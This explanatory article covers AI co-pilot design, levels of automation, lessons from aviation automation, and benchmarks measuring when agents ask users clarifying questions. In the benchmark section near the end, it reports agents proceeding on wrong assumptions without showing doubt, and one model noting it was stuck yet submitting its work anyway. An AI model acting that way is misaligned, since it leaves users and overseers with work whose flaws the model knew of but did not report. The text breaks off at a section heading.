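# AI co-pilots and user control: how people guide AI assistants, and whether control makes them more satisfied

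## What a co-pilot design is and what "control" means

An AI co-pilot is an assistant that proposes or carries out the steps of a task while the user directs the work and has the final say. Software companies borrowed the word from aviation and have used it since 2021 for programs that help people write code, documents and emails. A co-pilot design lies between working by hand and full automation, in which the user states a task and the system carries it out without further input.

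Suppose a sales manager has to send the board a four-page report on the last quarter. By hand, she collects the figures, works out what they mean, writes the report and sends it. With full automation, she types one sentence, and the software writes the report and sends it to the board. With a co-pilot, she asks for an outline and cuts a section the board will not care about. In the draft, the software gives pricing as the cause of a weak March. She knows the cause was a warehouse fire, so she corrects the paragraph, asks for a shorter ending, rereads the report and sends it. Even if the software wrote nine-tenths of the words, this is still a co-pilot design because she set the goal, steered the draft, corrected it and could have refused to send it.

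An agent, in current usage, is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. Some agents work alone from start to finish. Others pause for the user's input, often with an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. So an agent can also be a co-pilot. If it waits for the manager's approval before sending the email, she has the final say on sending it, though perhaps on little else.

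Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" when a person must act or approve at some point before its work takes effect. That person can have very different roles. A data labeller rates or corrects outputs so that a developer can train a model, and may never use the finished product. A hired reviewer checks outputs for the firm that runs the system. A regulator may require an organisation to appoint someone to oversee a system that makes decisions about other people, such as loan applicants. In a co-pilot design, the human in the loop is the end user, who wants the report, knows what it is for and has to answer for it. The end user's satisfaction matters in practice because someone who dislikes the arrangement can often go back to writing without the co-pilot.

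### From direct manipulation to delegation

The dispute over how much to hand to software is older than generative AI. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), published later that year, contains excerpts from the debates.

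Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at what they want to change, act in small reversible steps and see the effect at once. One of his examples was FilmFinder, which showed some 1,500 films as dots on a chart. Users removed dots by dragging a slider for length or narrowing the range of years until a few titles remained. Shneiderman argued that people who work this way can predict what each action will do and feel in charge, and therefore take responsibility for the outcome. ACM (1997), the computing society behind one of the conferences, summarized his case in its press release: agents work autonomously, whereas most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

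Maes's software agents learned a user's habits, took the initiative and kept running while the user did something else. She thought people would need them because the web had grown too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and everyone had too much to keep track of. Her lab's Kasbah agents show the kind of control she had in mind, in which the user sets the limits and leaves the details to the agent, much as a car owner does with a mechanic. Someone selling a U2 album would tell the agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, sell within two months and hold out on price until near the end, and the agent would do the haggling.

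Maes and Shneiderman ended closer together than the title of their exchange suggests. Maes said that users must be able to hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control, and that an agent complements a good interface but cannot replace it. Shneiderman replied that he might have written her last slide himself. He also conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive algorithms could be useful beneath the surface, as long as the part the user touches stays predictable. Maes pointed out that some of their remaining disagreement came from working on different problems. Shneiderman built for professionals with orderly databases, while she built for untrained people on a disorderly web and chose problems where a wrong suggestion does little harm. Neither presented an experiment comparing the two approaches on the same task, and Shneiderman closed by pleading for tests with real users.

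Later co-pilot products combined the delegation Maes wanted with at least the promise of the control Shneiderman wanted. GitHub (2021) launched GitHub Copilot in June 2021 as an "AI pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or entire functions, which the programmer could accept, edit or ignore. In March 2023 Microsoft (2023) extended the name to Word, Excel, Outlook and its other office programs, and assured users that "you're always in control". In Word, Copilot wrote a first draft for the user to edit, and Microsoft admitted that the draft would sometimes be "usefully wrong". The co-pilot metaphor suits this arrangement because, as Sellen and Horvitz write in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, it mainly implies that the human pilot makes the critical decisions.

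By 2026 the products had moved further towards delegation. In March, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on Copilot Cowork, which plans and performs work across Microsoft's programs after the user describes the desired outcome. Microsoft says the plan runs in the background and the user can make changes, pause the work or approve the next step at checkpoints. In a guide for customers, Microsoft contrasts this with Chat, where the user steers each step. In November, Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Chat and Cowork now share one starting screen and that another feature, Autopilot, was beginning to reach early customers. Because products with such different designs are all called "Copilot", readers can tell little from the name about how much control the user has, and need a way to describe how the work is divided.

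### Three ways of describing who does what

The oldest scheme in wide use is a single scale from human control to automation. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people operate underwater vehicles remotely. The table follows the version in *Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), with the manager's report added as an illustration.

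| Level | What the computer does | The manager's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | She writes everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every outline it can produce |
| 3 | Narrows the options | It shows three outlines |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes one outline |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | It sends the report when she clicks "allow" |
| 6 | Gives the human a set time to veto, then acts | It sends the report in ten minutes unless she cancels |
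| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | It sends the report and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | She learns of it if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it so decides | She may or may not get a notice |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | She has no way to step in |

The important step for a co-pilot is from level 5 to level 6. If the manager is at lunch, the report is not sent at level 5, but it goes to the board at level 6. She can veto it at either level, but at level 6 she can do so only while she is watching.

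A single number describes a whole system only crudely, and the scheme's originator helped refine it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation. The manager might let the system gather every sales figure unprompted but decide herself what to tell the board. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A manager who no longer writes the report has to read and check it instead, and some people find that work duller.

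Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected to placing designs on a single scale from human control to automation. Such a scale implies that more automation always means less human control, an idea he admitted repeating in his own textbook. He proposed separate axes for automation and human control. Playing the piano combines high control with low automation. An airbag combines high automation with low control, since nobody has time to intervene in a crash, and a mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for high levels of both, especially for complex and poorly understood tasks. His example is a surgical robot, whose automation gives the surgeon finer control over incisions in organs that are hard to reach.

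He saw danger in both too much automation and too much human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX were so sure of one automatic flight-control system that they left it out of the user manual, and the pilots had no training in how to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why aircraft have interlocks that block reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

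The surgical robot shows that automation need not reduce control, but a given writing assistant may not escape that trade-off. The surgeon's hands guide the instrument throughout, whereas the manager has to read the draft to influence it. Even if she can change every paragraph, she may change none because the text looks finished. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the user could have caught the error, such as a failure to mention the warehouse fire. A frequent cause is automation bias, the tendency of people to favour a machine's advice over other evidence, or to act only when the machine prompts them. Shneiderman's axes have no units, and a designer who places a product high on the control axis may be recording only the control it offers, which can be much more than users exercise.

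A third scheme starts from the worker. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced the Human Agency Scale, which grades tasks by how much human involvement they need:

- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: agent and human form an equal partnership that outperforms either alone.
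- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

H1 and H2 favour automation, while H3 to H5 favour augmentation, meaning AI that adds to a person's work without taking it over. Shao and colleagues say that higher levels are not inherently better. The definitions leave a gap, because H3 includes a claim about results, and H4 and H5 depend on what the AI cannot do alone. A manager who could hand over the whole report with no loss of quality, but would rather write it with the assistant, has no obvious place on the scale.

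Other researchers have since used the Human Agency Scale to configure agents. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, adapts the scale's levels as A1 to A5. Each level sets the agent's instructions, when it should turn to the human and what the human may decide. At A2, the agent acts autonomously and requests input only at key points. Microsoft's description of Cowork comes close to A2, which would put the product on the automation side of the scale even though its name includes "Copilot". Cowork also lets the user approve changes before they take effect, which is level 5 on the older ten-level scale, in the middle. The two placements are compatible because the Human Agency Scale measures how much the person takes part, while the upper half of the ten-level scale is mostly about who can stop an action and who is told about it.

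### Control, the feeling of control, and satisfaction

Studies of co-pilots often slide between four things that need separate measurement.

Controllability is how easily and how far a user can change what the system has produced or is doing. It is a property of the system, so a researcher can examine it without asking for anyone's opinion. For example, the researcher can check whether a user can change one paragraph without the system rewriting the others, how many steps that takes, and whether the correction is kept in the next draft. In experiments, researchers usually vary controllability by letting one group edit the output while another has to accept it as it is.

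Perceived control is how far the user feels in charge, whether or not the controls have any effect. Researchers typically measure it by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement such as "I felt in control". It can be higher or lower than controllability. A placebo control, a setting or button that appears to work but lacks its stated effect, may make users feel more in control without giving them more influence. A powerful setting three menus deep does not make users feel more in control if they never find it.

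Satisfaction is the user's own rating of the system, the process or the result, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Some studies ask a single question, while the Questionnaire for User Interaction Satisfaction, from Shneiderman's laboratory, has 71 items that range from small details of the screen to general impressions. In his published debate with Maes, Shneiderman called satisfaction a secondary measure, after learning time, speed, errors and how well people remember the system. It matters whether people are rating the process or the result, because the manager might enjoy steering the draft but think the report mediocre.

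Researchers can measure willingness to use a system by asking people about it or by observing what they choose. Shao and colleagues asked workers to rate, from "not at all" to "entirely", how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do it completely. They also asked how much collaboration would be needed "to complete this task effectively", and used the answers to set the level on the Human Agency Scale. The paper treats those answers as the level of involvement workers want, but the question is about what the task requires, and a person can think collaboration is necessary and still resent it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that stated wishes are also limited because they concern what people want AI to do, and working with a system an employer has already installed is a different situation.

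In an experiment that Hornbæk and colleagues describe, Roy and colleagues instead observed whether people operating a simulated crane used the automation or took over by hand. Their choice depended on how accurate they believed the automation to be and how easy the job was to do themselves. Either of those can change while the controls stay the same, so heavier use of a co-pilot is weak evidence that people value being in control of it. Maes made a related point in 1997, that people sometimes want to be couch potatoes and let an agent pick a film. Someone in that mood would score high on willingness and low on perceived control, and might be perfectly satisfied.

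## The argument for putting the user in charge

If people can be satisfied without being in control, designers need another reason to insist on control. Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz, two researchers at Microsoft, offer several in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay they first circulated in 2023. They like the word "co-pilot" because it leads people to expect an assistant that works under human direction, converses fluently and takes some initiative in pursuing shared goals. A co-pilot also has a defined set of skills that add to the pilot's, and it acts as a backup, monitoring the situation and taking over tasks when needed. Most importantly, the pilot assigns tasks and takes them back, understands the flight as a whole and bears ultimate responsibility for it.

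That describes a relationship without giving a reason to prefer it. The reasons are spread through the rest of the essay, and together they make roughly this argument:

1. The person who uses an AI system answers for the result.
2. To do that, the person must be able to notice when the system goes wrong and put things right.
3. People who merely watch a machine gradually lose that ability.
4. People who keep doing part of the work keep the ability, and they are happier.
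5. So designers should keep users engaged in the work and leave the final decision to them.

Whether users should be responsible for the result is largely a question of values. Sellen and Horvitz devote most of their evidence to the factual question of whether watching an AI work erodes users' ability, and they present it as four lessons from aviation and industrial control.

### Four lessons from cockpits and control rooms

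Most of the lessons go back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied people running industrial processes. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

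People are bad at monitoring machines. Experiments from the 1940s onwards showed that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants required operators to keep a log to make them look at the instruments, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She saw a deeper problem in asking operators to check the decisions of an automatic system that was installed because it decides better and faster than they do. At best, they can judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

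People also take over badly when they have not been involved. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a failing automatic system gets no such time to prepare. Sellen and Horvitz add that drivers using adaptive cruise control can take longer to respond to hazards.

Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After monitoring for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people develop it by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of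 people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Sellen and Horvitz base the lesson about trust on analyses of early autopilot accidents, which found automation bias among pilots, and on evidence of the same bias among people who work with AI. They rely less on Bainbridge, who noted only that operators stop monitoring automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

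### China Airlines Flight 006

Sellen and Horvitz's main example is a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. The Boeing 747 was on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, when the outer engine on the right wing lost thrust. The remaining engines pushed unevenly, so the plane tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left, but it could not move the rudder, which pilots use to correct such an imbalance.

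The captain knew about the engine and could see the plane slowing down, so he concentrated on the airspeed. For some time the other instruments showed little wrong. The best clue was the position of the control wheel, but he did not routinely check it and his hands were not on it. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds he switched off the autopilot to bring the nose down faster. By then the plane had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It went into an uncontrolled dive through cloud, and both pilots lost track of which way was up. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

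The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine fault and failure to monitor the flight instruments, and lists over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It adds that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Three years before the report, Bainbridge had warned that an automatic system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large, and the operator then has to deal with it all at once.

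The accident is good evidence for the lessons about taking over and trust. It is weaker evidence about watching, because the captain was busy and looking too hard at one dial, rather than staring at a quiet display. The NTSB considered boredom, monotony and fatigue, and concluded that they had not impaired his performance. The case provides almost no evidence about fading skills, because he had flown more than 15,000 hours and had passed a simulator check three months earlier. His training had recommended switching off the autopilot when an engine lost power, but he left it on.

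A single accident also cannot show how often relying on an autopilot does harm, or how many accidents autopilots prevent. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and the plane had reached its destination both times without further incident. The evidence in Bainbridge's paper is mixed. In experiments by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex.

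### What Sellen and Horvitz ask of designers

The essay ends with five groups of recommendations, and the support for them varies.

| What designers should do | Examples | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in the loop | Limit how much the system does before the user steps in; let software check the person's work, as a spell checker does | Evidence about watching and taking over, mostly from plants, cockpits and cars |
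| Put human agency first | Give users the final decision and a choice of how closely to oversee the work; leave them the parts that call for creativity or social judgment | Mainly values: responsibility and enjoyment of work |
| Build people's skills | Design the assistant as a coach; help people learn to instruct it and assess its work | Evidence that unused skills fade, and a judgment that they are worth keeping |
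| Make the system intelligible | Show what it can do, give feedback and warn of problems in time | Evidence about taking over, and established design guidelines |
| Encourage the right amount of trust | Indicate uncertainty; show new users examples of wrong output | Evidence of automation bias, though the authors want more research on remedies |

The recommendation to put the human in charge depends least on evidence about performance. In the published version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz acknowledge that human oversight does not always lead to better outcomes and that machines may be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses, a caveat missing from the 2023 preprint. They still want a person in charge in those cases because somebody has to be accountable for making sure that the decision uses the best information and takes account of its consequences.

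Accountability can also work against the user. Sellen and Horvitz cite the researcher Madeleine Elish, who warned that people take the blame for accidents even when a badly designed system is at fault. A user who formally has the final say, but has no realistic chance of catching the error, takes the blame for something they couldn't control. The argument from responsibility therefore supports controls that users can exercise in practice, but gives little support to a button that only records their consent.

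There is limited evidence that involvement makes people happier. Sellen and Horvitz cite the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who found that people are happiest when absorbed in tasks that stretch their talents. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual. She also cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, in which operators of more controllable processes reported a stronger feeling of achievement, less stress and better health. That study found only correlations. Its results on stress and health also held whether the operator or good automation kept the process under control, so it does not show that people need to control the process themselves.

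### How far a user resembles a pilot

All four lessons concern people who monitor, so they count as much against a co-pilot that leaves the user only approving as against full automation with a human watching. If the sales manager's assistant works alone for three hours and then asks her to click "allow", she is in much the same position as the operator in Bainbridge's control room. She has not followed the work, so she has to judge the result by whether it looks acceptable, and she can click without reading, just as operators filled in logs without noticing the numbers. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's analysis to office work in which AI agents do the job and a human operator is supposed to monitor them and may step in if something goes wrong.

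Taking over is easier in office work than in flying, though. The manager can take her time rereading a draft and can easily stop the assistant, but nobody can pause an aircraft in the air. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. So the lesson about taking over matters most when an assistant does something the user cannot undo, such as emailing the board.

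People stay alert when an assistant's drafts have a mistake on every page, but they have little reason to read closely when the assistant is nearly always right. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators would so rarely have to intervene.

Closer checking also adds work. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their workload. For the same reason, a co-pilot that the user has to check line by line may be worse than no co-pilot.

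Pilots and users of AI assistants also differ in training. The captain of a 747 can fly the plane, and airlines maintain that skill with simulator sessions in which instructors introduce faults. Many people use an AI assistant because they cannot do the task themselves. Someone who has never programmed can ask an agent to build an online shop, but cannot take over when the payment code fails. That person has no programming skill to lose, but a habit of delegating may keep them from acquiring any. Bainbridge observed of control rooms that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is inadequate, the human is in no position to say which decisions are right.

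Such a user can still direct the assistant. The shop's owner knows what the shop sells, who buys from it and which mistakes would be embarrassing. The sales manager is even better placed, because she knows about the warehouse fire and could write the report herself. Many users can direct the work because they know its purpose and circumstances, even though they have little or no skill in the task. That supports giving them control over goals and the final decision, but it is a much weaker reason to ask them to approve technical steps they do not understand.

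A human co-pilot is also supposed to challenge the pilot's mistakes, which an obedient assistant does not do. In 1977, two airliners collided on a runway at Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Investigators cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge the KLM captain as a contributing factor. Sellen and Horvitz use the case to warn against deferring too much to a captain or an autopilot. Yet they also call the co-pilot "subservient to direction from the pilot", and a designer who followed only that phrase could build an assistant that never objects. If the manager had forgotten about the fire and asked for a paragraph blaming pricing, such an assistant would write it, even with the warehouse's incident report in its files.

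The tension is easy to resolve in principle, because an assistant can object and still leave the decision to the user. Sellen and Horvitz include backup and monitoring in their description of a co-pilot, and suggest that software should sometimes watch the person. Objections have to come early enough to be useful, and the user has to listen. On Flight 006, the first officer told the captain that the plane was banking right, but the captain was already losing control. The NTSB recommended training captains to make full use of their crew's knowledge, which suggests that users of AI co-pilots may also need to learn when to take an objection seriously.

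### Tools, partners and day-long tasks

Shneiderman would rather not treat AI as a partner at all. Sellen and Horvitz cite his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) as a call to treat AI systems purely as smart tools, and present their own view as an alternative. The predictability and personal responsibility he defended in 1997 are harder to preserve with a "partner" that acts on its own initiative. Calling software a partner can also suggest that it shares the blame, but it can't do so in any way that would help the manager in front of her board.

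Much of this dispute is about words, since Shneiderman also wants extensive automation and Sellen and Horvitz also want the human in charge. But it affects design when the assistant notices something the user has not asked about, because people do not expect a tool to interrupt them with doubts about their plan. Users have reason to prefer something closer to a colleague if they want to be told when their explanation is wrong, and a tool if they want every action to be predictable.

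A newer objection is that AI systems have become too capable for close direction to make sense. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. A year later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of one Anthropic model at about five hours and that of its successor, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities of public models were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

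Even 12 hours is a working day and a half. If an assistant can do that much alone, a user who directs every step mostly slows it down. She could work more efficiently by stating the task, leaving, and checking the result, or by running several assistants at once, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers often do. A success rate of only one in two may be good enough if failures waste little and are easy to spot. The user can discard a failed attempt and try again, and if each attempt has an even chance of success, she will need two on average.

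That reasoning holds for software that has to pass a test, but it is harder to apply to the board report, because no automatic test will reveal that the weak March had a different cause. METR's update also covered tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended work. Cotra, who works at METR, also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, since the plausible range ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

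Results from workplaces are less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI had found and 41 times what Google had found. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six current models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

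These results are a good reason to check an assistant's work today, but a weak argument for co-pilot designs in general. If time horizons keep doubling every few months, an argument that depends on what models cannot yet do will need constant revision. A more durable argument is that an assistant can do a task well without knowing what the user wants. It could write an excellent report and still not know that the manager would rather admit a mistake to the board than blame a supplier. She will also have to defend the report. Even OpenAI, which aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, says that its current agents work under human direction and that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release systems.

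This reply supports less control than defenders of co-pilots might hope. Someone who knows exactly what she wants can say so at the start and judge the result at the end, keeping her goals and her responsibility without steering in between. Steering becomes valuable when people discover what they want by seeing the work in progress, as the manager does when the outline shows her a section the board will not care about. It is also valuable when an early mistake is hard to undo or hard to find in the finished product. These conditions are more common in some tasks than in others, so neither METR's figures nor the aviation cases can settle how much direction an assistant needs.

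The published version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* acknowledges that people may prefer automation without detailed oversight when the stakes are low, the system's behaviour and goals are well understood, and the user's habits or general settings guide what it does. The manager might, for example, let the assistant collect the sales figures in the same format as last quarter. Explaining to the board why March was weak would still need her attention, because the explanation depends on information that she has and the assistant may not.

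## When the assistant should act, ask or wait

To collect figures on its own but stop before explaining a weak month to the board, the manager's assistant needs a way to tell such steps apart. Horvitz proposed a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He wanted to combine the direct manipulation that Shneiderman defended with the kind of agents Maes was building, in interfaces where either the user or the software can take the next step. Under his rule, the software estimates how likely the user is to want an action, then compares what she can expect to gain or lose if it acts, asks or waits.

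### LookOut, the calendar assistant

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings in Microsoft Outlook. Whenever someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the reader would want to look at the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked whether the reader wanted help if it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. The reader could correct the appointment before saving it.

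Other features limited the disruption from wrong guesses. If LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If nobody answered its question, it apologised and disappeared. Horvitz also timed several users and found that they spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. Users could start LookOut with a click and set the thresholds for asking and acting. The paper does not test whether LookOut saved people time or whether they liked it, so the argument for the rule is theoretical.

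### Deriving the thresholds

Let p be the probability that the user wants a given action. Suppose the manager's assistant has finished a new version of the report and could replace the old one in a folder she shares with her team. Waiting changes nothing, so its value is 0. Replacing the file is worth 100 points if she wants that and −60 if she doesn't, because she then has to notice the change and restore the old version. Asking her subtracts 10 points for the time and attention it takes, and we assume for now that she always answers correctly. Horvitz used a scale from 0 to 1, but the thresholds are the same on any scale.

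The expected value of each option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Waiting: 0
- Acting: 100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60
- Asking: 100p − 10

If the assistant asks, she says yes to a wanted action and no to an unwanted one, and loses 10 points either way, so asking is worth 100p − 10 points on average. That is better than waiting when p is above 0.10. Acting is worth 160p − 60, which is better than asking when p is above 50/60, or about 0.83. The assistant should therefore wait when p is below 0.10, ask when it is between 0.10 and 0.83, and act when it is higher. If the assistant had no way to ask, it should act whenever p exceeded 0.375.

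If the action is emailing the report to the board, the manager cannot take it back, so an unwanted email loses 600 points. Acting is now worth 700p − 600, which beats asking only when p is above about 0.97. An assistant that is 90% sure should replace the file without asking, since acting is worth 84 points and asking 80. It should ask before sending the email, because acting is then worth only 30 points. Reversibility therefore matters as much as accuracy, and it is often easier to improve. Getting from 90% to 98% certainty may require a better model, but a product team can make an email reversible by holding it in an outbox for an hour, provided the manager looks there in time.

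Horvitz's framework can also cover careless answers, which he did not discuss. Suppose the manager approves every action she wants but rejects only half of those she doesn't want. Asking about the shared file is then worth 100p − 30(1 − p) − 10, or 130p − 40, and the range of p in which the assistant should ask shrinks at both ends.

| Situation | Wait below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
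| She can undo the action and reads every question | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.83 | 0.83 |
| She cannot undo it and reads every question | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
| She can undo it but catches half of the unwanted actions | 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.67 | 0.67 |
| She cannot undo it and catches half of the unwanted actions | 0.78 | 0.78 and 0.97 | 0.97 |

If a user is careless, asking her a question at the upper end prevents too little harm to justify the interruption. At the lower end, the assistant should keep quiet, because she may approve something she doesn't want. If she catches fewer than about 27% of unwanted changes to the shared file, asking is never the best option.

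Putting an approval prompt in front of a dangerous action can leave it unsafe if the user is careless. In the last row of the table, a careless user is equally likely to want the email sent or not. Asking her has an expected value of −110 points, so the assistant would do better not to bring up the email.

A general formula helps to explain the upper threshold. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, L is the harm from an unwanted action, c is the burden of a question, and r is the share of unwanted actions that the user catches when asked, then asking is better than acting when rL(1 − p) is greater than c. The left side is the harm that the question is expected to prevent. It falls to zero if the user never reads the question, however dangerous the action.

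### How often agents ask

A language-model agent usually has a tool for asking the user questions, and decides as it works whether to use it. Models differ widely in how often they ask. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web-browser tasks. Another language model played the users, who ranged from experts to retired people and phrased each request in their own words, often leaving out requirements. When the task was to do something, such as send an email or book a stay, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 53.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3% and Grok 4.6 in 2.8%. When the task was to find information, the rates fell to 23.0%, 11.8% and 1.3%.

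Asking more before actions than before searches roughly follows Horvitz's rule, since a wrong search result is easier to fix than an unwanted booking. Agents also adjusted to how much control the user asked for. On action tasks, they asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review the work first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

Data from real use are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and in 13% of cases it stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic interprets the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty,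 but admits that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Whether they ask about the right things

An experiment can test that more directly because the researchers know what is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. One database task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied the missing information only if the question addressed one of the gaps. The table gives the results for the database tasks, where a model passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

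| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions aimed at a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model passed more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. These pass rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could rarely pass without asking, and an agent that resolved three gaps out of four still failed. Newer models have also replaced the four they tested. The low share of gaps that the models found is more informative. The OpenAI models mostly carried on with a wrong assumption and showed no sign of doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 more often wrote in its reasoning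 that it was stuck, but then submitted its work anyway.

The newer models in PersonaCUABench had a similar problem. Of the 609 questions they asked, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. Some of those 53% were probably worth asking, since a request to confirm a booking is also about something the user has already said. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, found that the agents often failed to recognise when they needed to ask, although it rated the form of their questions as nearly perfect.

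Assistants also ask late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran three models through 100 sessions each of simulated office work, with information missing from the instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked put their first question, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through the work. The paper says GPT-5.2 asked too much, which is debatable because every task had something missing, although agents could complete some of them anyway.

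To measure the effect of the delay, Gulati and colleagues stopped agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information at fixed points. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded 40% of the time, counting the best of three attempts. Agents that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as those that had known it from the start. Agents that learned it 30% of the way through succeeded 50% of the time, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Missing details about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway. Some of these results come from only a handful of tasks, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that has misunderstood the goal bases all its later work on the mistake.

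### What prompting and training change

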